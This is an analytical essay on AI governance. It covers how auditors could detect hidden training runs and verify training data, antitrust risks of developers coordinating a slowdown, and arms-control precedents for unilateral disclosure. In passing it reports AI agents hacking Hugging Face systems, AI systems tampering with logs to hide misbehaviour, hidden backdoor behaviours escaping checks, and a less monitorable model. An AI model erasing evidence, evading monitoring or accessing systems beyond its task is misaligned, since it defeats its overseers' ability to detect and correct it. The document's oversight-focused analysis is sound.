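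There may be an innocent reason, since chips fail and sometimes sit idle between jobs. If maintenance records show that 5% of the cluster's time was lost this way, that accounts for another 3.6 million hours and leaves 3.4 million unexplained. At the rate of $10^{15}$ operations a second from an earlier example, that is enough for about $1.2\times10^{25}$ operations, which exceeds the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A developer could therefore use less than 5% of a large cluster's monthly capacity for a hidden training run big enough to concern a regulator.

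The declared work needs checking too. If the training run used $10^{26}$ operations, it should have taken about 28 million chip-hours at $10^{15}$ operations per second per chip, rather than 40 million. The developer may have run its chips inefficiently, or it may have hidden another run inside the declared one. A verifier could repeat a short part of the run and time it to help show whether inefficiency explains the gap.

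This check depends on knowing how many chips the developer uses. If it secretly rented another 10,000 elsewhere, their 7.2 million hours would be missing from both sides of the account, which would still balance. Purchase records, cloud contracts and electricity use would help to find these chips. Most of this information is too sensitive to publish, but an auditor could see it and report only how many hours remain unexplained.

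### Proving what went into a model

Researchers are also developing ways to prove how a developer trained a model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call any such procedure a proof of training data. The developer gives a verifier a transcript containing the training data in order, the training settings and a series of checkpoints saved during training. The verifier repeats the training between some of these checkpoints and sees whether the resulting model nearly matches the developer's next checkpoint.

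Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier repeats only a sample. Checking 50 stretches of training at random would have about a 92% chance of finding a false one if 5% were false, but only a 5% chance if one in 1,000 were. Choi and colleagues add a test that needs less computation. A model temporarily does better on text it has just learned from, so the transcript is suspect if a checkpoint does no better than usual on the batch it has supposedly just seen.

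In experiments, checks on training runs caught all the attacks known from earlier research, but the models were far smaller than today's. A small amount of secretly added data, perhaps enough to teach a model a hidden behaviour, could still escape notice. Repeating a run exactly is difficult because chips introduce tiny numerical differences, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance, which a dishonest developer could exploit. Reinforcement learning is probably harder still to check, because much of the training material comes from the model's own attempts at tasks. Even a perfect proof about one model wouldn't rule out that the developer has another it hasn't disclosed.

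Shavit (2023) addresses that last problem in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* He proposes that chips occasionally save a trace of the model they are training, which inspectors could later retrieve and ask the developer to explain. Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of chips. If a secret run used 10,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them. But the scheme requires suitable chips, and somebody has to track where chips go so that a developer can't secretly collect a large number.

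In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) identified six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with considerable redundancy, but that many of the technologies had not yet been built or stress-tested. An agreement made soon would therefore rely heavily on evaluators, accounts and employees.

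### Whether training runs are easier to hide than missile silos

A cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide from the satellites that Belfield mentioned, because it draws 140 megawatts if each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts with cooling. Anthropic has remarked that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, but this seems doubtful for the sites of the largest runs.

Satellites can't show what the chips are doing, though. A cluster training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions, whereas a missile silo's purpose is fairly clear. Smaller runs are also easy to conceal. At the same assumed speed, 5,000 chips could perform $10^{25}$ operations in 23 days while drawing about 7 megawatts, which wouldn't stand out in an ordinary data centre. A training run may also end before an inspector arrives, leaving a model that fits on a few disks, whereas a silo stays in place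 for years. So Anthropic is right about smaller runs and about what happens inside large ones, but much less so about the clusters where developers train their biggest models.

### Records to keep now

An inspector who arrives after a run has ended depends on what the developer kept. Suppliers will have their own records of chips and electricity, but the following are difficult or impossible to reconstruct:

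- who used each unreleased model and when, including AI agents
- which jobs ran on which chips, including failed and cancelled jobs
- the random values, data order and intermediate checkpoints of each training run
- each version of the graders' code and what the graders could see
- what agents did, and whether a monitor was running at the time
- staff messages about incidents and exceptions to safety rules

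AI systems, as well as people, might tamper with a developer's logs. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record AI activity as critical to security. An agent that can edit its own log could remove the evidence before any person reads it. Publishing a hash of the logs every hour would expose changes made after each hash, but not those an agent made before it. Agents also shouldn't have permission to edit the logs.

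Storage is affordable for most of the list. If a developer saved 500 checkpoints of two terabytes each and paid \$20 a month per terabyte, it would spend \$20,000 a month, which is very little compared with the \$280 million training run in the earlier example. Full transcripts from tens of thousands of agents may be too much to keep forever. The developer could commit to all of each week's transcripts and use a public random number drawn afterwards to choose which ones to keep, so that nobody, including the agents, would know the selection in advance.

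## Legal limits and penalties for the developer that discloses

The records and statements that let outsiders check on a developer can also become evidence against it in court. In September 2026, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) for allegedly agreeing to slow down AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their lawyers built the complaint almost entirely from executives' public statements. A developer's legal risk depends heavily on whether it acts alone or with its rivals.

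### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. A company can't conspire with itself, so one that decides alone to postpone a model doesn't break Section 1, even if customers wait as long as they would under a cartel.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies this to the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme. He sees little antitrust risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and considerable risk if developers sign a contract to pause. The risk of using a shared auditor falls in between, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A pause required by law wouldn't violate antitrust law.

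Some agreements, such as price-fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts don't consider any justification for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight think the choice between these standards would decide the outcome for a pacing agreement. A joint promise to slow capability development looks much more like a limit on output than a joint promise to fund safety research while each company sets its own schedule.

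Safety might not count as a justification even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient with frontier AI, because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. He doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out whether it would.

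Antitrust law also allows companies to react to one another without agreeing. Judge Richard Posner wrote in a case about text-message prices, "Express collusion violates antitrust law; tacit collusion does not" (quoted in Mondaq's *Ten Design Guidelines to Mitigate the Risk of AI Pricing Tool Noncompliance*). In his example, a company raises its price and counts on its competitors to follow, but never communicates with them about it. A developer that publishes its practices partly to change what rivals expect is communicating with them, so Posner's example doesn't quite cover it, even though such communication doesn't amount to an agreement.

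### When publishing becomes risky

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, can act against an invitation to collude even if no one accepts it, because it treats the invitation itself as an unfair method of competition. In 2004, the head of Valassis, a company that printed advertising inserts for newspapers, described on a public call with investors how his company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. Although he had spoken publicly, the FTC charged Valassis with inviting collusion, and the company settled in 2006.

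Companies can also end up negotiating through announcements about their future plans. In the 1990s, the Justice Department accused eight airlines of bargaining through a shared fare database, where they posted future increases, watched how the others responded, and revised the increases until everyone matched. AI developers that kept revising their release dates in response to one another's announcements could attract the same suspicion.

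Regular exchanges of data can also create legal risk. Agri Stats collected figures from meat processors and gave them detailed industry reports. According to the American Action Forum, the reports allegedly helped producers raise prices and cut output, and the Justice Department reached a settlement with the company. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that private plaintiffs also accused poultry processors of using the service to reduce supply together.

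Figures that a developer publishes are easier to defend than a report that only competitors receive, because customers and regulators can see them too. But if companies agreed to publish a common quarterly report on research automation, that would be closer to an exchange of information between competitors. Each company would probably be safer deciding independently to use a template that another had published.

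### How EU law differs

Article 101 of the EU's main competition treaty also covers concerted practices, in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even though they have no agreement to do so. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that EU enforcers believe they can pursue collusion through pricing algorithms on this basis. The European Commission takes a similar view in its guidelines on horizontal cooperation (cooperation between competitors). Berger explains in *Emerging antitrust risks in the expanded use of AI* that competitors using the same pricing algorithm will probably breach Article 101 even if they never directly agree.

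The guidelines are less strict about public announcements. In the 2011 edition, the Commission wrote that a genuinely public announcement by one company generally isn't a concerted practice. It made an exception for competitors who answer one another's announcements until they reach a common understanding. In the 2023 edition, which replaced it, the Commission still recognises that companies can collude through public statements.

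In a case about container shipping, the Commission examined price increases that shipping lines regularly announced but weren't obliged to charge. It suspected that the announcements gave customers little useful information but let the lines test one another's intentions. In 2016, the lines promised to make their announcements more useful to customers and to treat the announced prices as maximums. An AI developer should therefore ask whether anyone except its rivals has a use for what it is about to publish.

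### Three statements by one developer

Suppose a developer is considering three statements:

- (a) "No grader saw the chain of thought in any of last year's training runs."
- (b) "We will stop training any model that can break into a well-defended network without help."
- (c) "We will delay our next model by six months if our two closest rivals delay theirs."

Statement (a) carries very little antitrust risk in the United States or the EU. It describes the past, doesn't mention prices or output, and helps customers judge the model. The risk would rise if the statement were part of an organised exchange of information between competitors.

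Statement (b) is somewhat riskier because it concerns future output. But the company would stop because of what its own model can do, whatever its rivals did, and customers who plan to use the model have good reason to want to know. The outcome is less clear if several companies publish the same threshold soon after meeting to discuss it, because a court could infer an agreement from the meeting and the matching policies.

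Statement (c) is much riskier. It offers a specific limit on output in return for the same limit from rivals, and a rival could accept just by postponing its model. This closely resembles the Valassis case, although Valassis was offering to end a price war. It is unsettled whether the FTC would treat an offer about safety the same way. It is also unsettled whether a rival's public delay would complete an agreement in the United States or a concerted practice in the EU.

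Anthropic has already published a more cautious version. In June, Felstead reports, the company wrote that it expected to slow down or stop temporarily if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". The statement didn't name a rival, date or duration, and it depended on a verification system that doesn't yet exist. That probably makes it safer than (c), though it is still conditional on what competitors do.

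Unfortunately, (c) may be the most useful of the three for reaching an agreement, because it tells rivals exactly how the company would respond to them. The company could instead tell legislators that it would support a law delaying everyone's next model. US courts generally protect lobbying, even when competitors jointly ask for a law that would restrict competition. Rivals would learn that the company is willing to wait, but they could not accept the offer just by holding back a model.

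### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Anthropic didn't need a waiver to commit to embedded evaluators, because that commitment didn't depend on its competitors.

Two days later, Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. The next day, OpenAI policy chief Chris Lehane confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He said the three didn't need a waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today.

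Both companies could be right, because they may have had different conversations in mind. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares warnings about model flaws and attacks to sharing information about cybersecurity threats, which the Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. AI companies already share some information of this kind. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes how the three use the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. Conversations about release dates, spending on training or the pace of development are closer to what companies compete on. A waiver matters mostly for these conversations, which a pacing agreement would require.

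Officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said combining one with regulation sounded like "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competitors. Stanley Woodward, then leading the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law was sufficient but offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

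Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, considerably more than the narrow waiver Amodei had described. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies fear a waiver would strengthen the largest ones.

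The critics' best argument, made by aicentral in *The “Safety” Cartel*, is that a company that helps decide how safe a model must be also influences when a competitor can release one. Supporters of clearer protection reply that legal uncertainty deters useful work. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased models would attract regulators' attention.

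### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* on 18 September. They want triple damages and an injunction against joint limits on the pace of development, computing power or release dates. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026), and the injunction they seek would leave each company free to take its own safety measures.

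The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' public support as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. They also trace the coordination back to July, when employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatures created common knowledge of what people in the industry believed, and the plaintiffs use them to argue that the companies conspired.

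The case is weak because endorsing the idea of a slower pace isn't the same as promising to slow down, and the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. But even a weak case is expensive to defend, and if this one goes forward, the plaintiffs can ask for internal documents. A cautious lawyer would probably advise executives not to respond publicly to one another's proposals.

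### What the law protects and how it could change

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives joint research ventures and organisations that set standards some protection under antitrust law. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and those that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. If ten million subscribers each lost \$2 a month for six months, damages would be \$120 million instead of \$360 million.

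Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial. The Act covers joint tests and exchanges of research data, but it excludes agreements that restrict how a participant markets or provides its products. Felstead concludes that it may not cover a pause in development. The Act does not protect a company that publishes alone, because there is no joint venture.

He proposes amending the Act to allow limits on output when a specific danger triggers them, through a transparent, temporary and reviewable process. A separate exemption could cover information about AI risks, as a 2015 law does for cybersecurity threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one that would still let the government seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct.

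The antitrust agencies could act sooner than Congress. In December 2024, they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for advice on a replacement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The old guidelines protected collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of a market, so they would hardly help the leading AI developers. The Mercatus Center wants the agencies to presume, under new guidelines, that genuine AI research ventures benefit competition if they keep to work such as research and testing.

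Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department would respond to a particular plan. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed an exemption but welcomed such guidance. One warned that if agencies began weighing safety against lost competition, they might have to consider many other social goals.

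Guidance is seriously limited because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. A business review letter wouldn't have stopped the subscribers from suing, although a judge might have found it persuasive. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to pause when a model crosses a specified threshold, but he doesn't expect one soon.

### Penalties for candour

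Publishing bad news can also lead to an investigation, give plaintiffs evidence, alarm investors or produce headlines that a silent rival avoids. These risks make disclosure less attractive, so in the earlier model of voluntary disclosure, more companies stay silent.

A company that lies about its safety practices may face claims that it deceived customers or investors. This liability makes honest statements more believable, because a company that is racing takes a bigger risk if it pretends to be careful. But punishing a company for disclosing accurate bad news only encourages companies to stay silent.

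Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a judge let a lawsuit proceed over how Anthropic advertised the amount of use customers get from Claude's top subscriptions. A vague safety claim could lead to a similar lawsuit, although this one isn't about safety. A specific claim such as "No grader saw the chain of thought in these four runs" is easier to defend than a broad one such as "we never train on the chain of thought".

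A stock-market listing gives a developer more to lose, both from disclosing risks and from withholding them. If a company worth \$1 trillion is selling 5% of its shares and an alarming disclosure lowers its value by 2%, it raises \$1 billion less. But it can't simply keep quiet, because US securities law requires it to describe material risks to investors and makes it liable for misleading omissions. Plaintiffs' lawyers can also compare its safety reports with what it tells investors. They would ask, for example, why Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and its listing documents differed on its threshold for accelerated research.

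Securities rules also restrict publicity that could stir up demand for shares before a listing. They exempt factual information that a company already publishes regularly for people other than investors, but not forecasts. A developer that begins quarterly safety reports well before listing can therefore continue them more easily than one that starts them during the listing process. There is little evidence of how investors react to such reports, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were still private when they made most of the disclosures described here.

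Directors also have duties to shareholders, which Holland & Knight lists among the risks of a pacing agreement. A shareholder could ask why the company published something that helped its rivals or its opponents in court. The company would have a better answer if it had recorded beforehand how it expected the disclosure to benefit it, for instance by making an agreement more likely.

### Whether the penalties appeared in 2026

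An official inquiry is a penalty for candour only if it began after the disclosure and wouldn't have happened without it. The Justice Department and the FTC started their inquiry into collaboration guidelines five months before the Hugging Face breach, so it can't have been a response to anything OpenAI disclosed in July. The Justice Department's AI task force, formed in November after the year's main disclosures, doesn't look like a penalty for one developer's candour either. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes the task force's job as coordinating enforcement across the department, including cases involving companies that merely use AI.

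The breach is also a poor test. Hugging Face had detected the attack before OpenAI traced it, so OpenAI couldn't count on keeping its role secret. If someone else had identified the source, OpenAI would have had to explain both the attack and its silence.

The clearest example of a penalty for disclosure is the criticism OpenAI drew from Senator Van Hollen after it reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, a fact only OpenAI had known. A company that ran no such tests, or didn't publish them, avoided this criticism. Bad publicity is a much milder penalty than a fine or a lawsuit, though.

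The subscribers sued within a week of Amodei's essay, but they object to coordination, and their claim isn't based on the companies' incident reports. They also sued Google and SpaceXAI, whose leaders had only expressed support. The evidence so far suggests that developers take a greater legal risk by publicly agreeing with one another than by publishing bad news about their own models.

### Credit for candour

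Aviation offers one model for protecting companies that report problems. The US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for a pilot's accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a system that NASA runs. The waiver doesn't cover crimes. A similar safe harbour could spare an AI developer regulatory fines for an incident it reported promptly and accurately, while leaving victims free to sue.

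Prosecutors could also give credit for disclosure. They already consider a company's compliance programme when deciding how to handle misconduct, and on 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance on evaluating these programmes at companies that build or use AI. Explicit credit for public incident reports would be a modest addition.

A safe harbour shouldn't protect a company that knew its statement was false or let the problem continue after reporting it. Otherwise a developer could publish a brief admission and carry on without penalty. A safe harbour wouldn't remove the advantage a rival gains by saying nothing. That advantage is the main argument for requiring every developer to disclose.

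### What developers already have to disclose

Several laws already require disclosure:

| Jurisdiction | Start | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents and summaries of internal-use risk assessments to the state |
| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report safety incidents to the state |
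| Illinois | 2028 | Have an independent auditor check compliance every year |
| European Union | August 2025 | Publish a summary of training content; for the most capable models, also assess risks and report serious incidents to regulators |

Tam's *United States* summarises the state laws and adds that Connecticut has adopted narrower rules on whistleblowers and internal risk reporting. Members of Congress have proposed mandatory audits and incident reports, but those bills haven't become law. The White House accord that six companies signed in September is voluntary.

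The duties have important gaps. California's definition of a critical incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and began during a test of hacking ability, so it is debatable whether California law required OpenAI to report the breach. California also receives the summaries of internal-use risks privately, so rivals can't use them to judge whether a company is keeping to an agreement.

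Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law that would also require regular public risk reports and a published review by an independent evaluator. It would apply to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, if the developer earns over \$500 million a year from AI or spends over \$1 billion on AI research and development.

Developers currently don't have to disclose publicly whether graders see the chain of thought, how much reasoning a design can hide, what share of research AI leads, when staff began using a model, or what they would do if rivals slowed down. If a law required any of these disclosures, a company could no longer show restraint just by making it, because companies that were racing would have to make it too. Rivals would have to judge the company by what it disclosed.

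## What followed earlier unilateral disclosures

Rival governments, and more recently rival AI companies, have often disclosed something first and waited to see whether anyone would respond. Some got a response within days, while others never did. A quick response doesn't prove that the disclosure caused it, since both rivals may have been reacting to the same crisis. Assessing a disclosure's effect therefore means considering who responded, how soon, whether an agreement followed, and what would probably have happened without the disclosure.

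### Small steps that invite a reply

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood described how a state could reduce tension with an enemy it didn't trust. The state would announce a concession, invite the enemy to respond however it liked, and carry out the concession on schedule even if the enemy didn't respond. Each step had to be easy to check and small enough to leave the state able to defend itself. The next step could be larger if the enemy reciprocated. If the enemy took advantage, the state would resist that move and then continue with the policy.

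Under this method, neither side has to wait for the other's promise before acting, as it would have to with a conditional offer. The method also relies on repeated concessions, because an enemy can dismiss a single gesture as propaganda. A long series of real concessions is better evidence of good intentions, because a hostile state would have to give up a lot to sustain it.

President John F. Kennedy did something similar on 10 June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't either. Eight weeks later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a trial of Osgood's idea. But the three governments had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban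 missile crisis had frightened both superpowers eight months before the announcement. The governments had also agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke, so his announcement didn't bring those talks about, though it may have helped them succeed.

In August 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took a larger step: he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests after about eighteen months.

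### Measuring each other's explosions

Part of the trouble was that the two governments disagreed about how to measure a test. In 1974 they had signed a treaty limiting underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, because American officials doubted that they could detect violations. Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion, $Y$, from the magnitude $m$ of the tremor it causes:

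$$m = a + b\log_{10} Y$$

The value of $a$ depends on the rock under the test site. Suppose that $b$ is 0.8 and the rock at the Soviet site adds 0.3 to every magnitude. An analyst who used the American value of $a$ would estimate the yield of a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test at about 360 kilotons, because $150\times10^{0.3/0.8}\approx 356$. This error could lead the two countries to argue about cheating for years even if neither had cheated.

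The United States and the Soviet Union settled much of this in the Joint Verification Experiment. In August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an explosion at the American test site in Nevada, and in September, American scientists measured one at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The Americans ran a cable into the ground near the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed it. Both sides could then compare that result with the seismic readings. They signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

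An agreement followed, and the experiment helped with the problem that had blocked it. But the two governments had negotiated the experiment, so it supports joint disclosure more than unilateral disclosure. The closest thing to a unilateral step came in 1986, when the Soviet Academy of Sciences let a private American group set up seismometers near the Kazakh site. Relations were also improving quickly under Gorbachev, which made every kind of agreement easier.

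AI developers could copy the technical idea of measuring the same known object. Two companies could run their monitorability tests on one open model. If the scores differed, the companies would learn how much of the difference between their own published figures came from the tests.

### The matched withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads from around the world and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar measures eight days later, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. The two sides withdrew thousands of warheads without negotiating a treaty, which would probably have taken years.

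Gorbachev's list covered many of the same categories as Bush's, which strongly suggests he was responding to it. The weapons' low value better explains his speed. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, had just dissolved, so short-range weapons in Europe had lost most of their purpose. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, both governments also worried about who would control the Soviet warheads if the country broke apart. Bush would have gained from withdrawing his own weapons even if Gorbachev had done nothing. In assurance game terms, unilateral restraint had a good payoff, so neither side needed much trust.

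Without a treaty, the two governments had no agreed inspections or common definitions. They also had no procedure for settling the matter when American officials later complained that Russia hadn't kept all its promises.

### The American warhead count of 2010

On 3 May 2010, the United States announced that its stockpile had contained 5,113 nuclear warheads the previous September. Britain followed 23 days later, promising to hold no more than 225. France had said in 2008 that it had fewer than 300. Russia and China published no totals, and no agreement on total stockpiles followed.

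Britain responded quickly, but it was an ally, and its new government wanted to make an impression at that month's conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The states whose figures mattered most to the United States disclosed nothing. The practice also proved fragile. The American government refused to publish a new total in 2019 and resumed in 2021, the year Britain raised its limit on warheads and stopped saying how many were ready for use.

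### Where the comparison with companies fails

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei himself compared a speed limit on self-improving AI to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country its deterrent. The comparison makes the prospects for companies look better than they are in at least two ways. A company that holds back a frontier model loses income immediately, while a superpower with thousands of spare warheads can give some up and still deter an attack. Disclosing some facts about AI research would also help a rival, whereas disclosing a warhead total doesn't help anyone build a warhead.

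Full reciprocity is also less likely when there are more parties. If each rival has an 80% chance of reciprocating a concession and they decide independently, a developer with five rivals has only about a 33% chance that all of them will, compared with 80% for a superpower with one opponent. The superpowers also had spy satellites and intelligence agencies to check on each other, which companies lack.

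Companies have one large advantage over states because a government can turn their voluntary practice into law. Companies may also need that help more than states do, since antitrust law limits what they can promise one another.

### Promises made at the White House in 2023

In July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including promises to test their models before release and to protect unreleased model weights. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple in 2024, making sixteen. The first seven acted together at the government's invitation, so no company really went first, but the later scoring of these promises shows how well companies keep such commitments when nobody enforces them.

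Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was a little over half of the available points, though OpenAI got 83%. For the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies got zero. Because the researchers counted only public evidence, and companies have reasons to keep their defences private, a company that got zero may still have protected its weights, but its rivals had no way to tell whether it had kept its word. Negotiators could avoid this by having each company also promise a report or an outside check on whether it did what it committed to do.

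The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score developers out of 100 for what they disclose, also shows that openness can decline. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall is probably because the researchers revised their questions and added companies, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people used their models.

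### How safety frameworks spread but the promise to pause did not

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 is the best candidate for a unilateral step that rivals copied. According to Obsolete, it was the first policy of its kind, and in it Anthropic promised to match more dangerous capabilities with stronger safeguards and to hold back a model if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI published its own framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and Meta did so in early 2025.

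Anthropic probably influenced the form of these documents, since several of them also tie safeguards to capability thresholds. But the evaluators who later became METR had been promoting the idea too, and the British government asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Governments also arranged the joint promise of 2024. Rivals might well have published something similar within a year or two without Anthropic.

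The most demanding part of the policy spread less well. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic itself dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also thought a single company might be unable to meet the highest security standards without government help.

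This is the reasoning of the assurance game. In 2023 Anthropic had promised restraint whatever its rivals did, and by 2026 it had decided that unilateral restraint brought too little benefit. Osgood would probably have called the original promise too large a first step. The new policy dropped the promise to pause but kept, and in some ways expanded, the company's duty to publish, including regular risk reports and a public plan for its safety work. Rivals also learned that Anthropic would rewrite a commitment that became too burdensome.

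### The September essay and OpenAI's reply

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to the first step.

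Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He now believed even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety research. His reasons for acting were the faster progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. For agreements between countries, he suggested starting with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought tests before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

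Altman answered the essay the same day. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) quotes him calling employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea" and saying "we will do the same". He also said that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. So he was ready to agree before the essay appeared, though it evidently gave him a specific promise to match.

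Carrying out the promises took longer. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 14 October, METR published its own conditions, which included private interviews with staff. Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR the next day, 33 days after the essay. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face about having it act as an evaluator.

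OpenAI took 65 days and gave its evaluators narrower assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of them and stresses that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily admitted credible evaluators, but he concluded that the scheme fell short of Altman's pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as part of its commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. A rival could have matched Anthropic's announcement in an afternoon, but giving evaluators the same access required months of work and some loss of control. OpenAI had done only part of that by December.

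### The White House accord

Seventeen days after the essay, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promised four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
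- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord extended outside assessment to companies that had made no such pledge, including Meta and xAI. But it commits them to much less than Amodei had proposed. It doesn't require employee-like access, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement establishes no common auditor or testing method. The companies agreed only to meet regularly to work out standards. The accord also doesn't limit the pace of development, a restriction Trump had opposed.

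The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* suggests the accord had another cause besides the essay. The companies promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. They also promised to adopt the controls whether or not a law required them. They didn't make this conditional on one another's conduct, so the accord is not quite a coordination agreement.

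### Talks on testing each other's models

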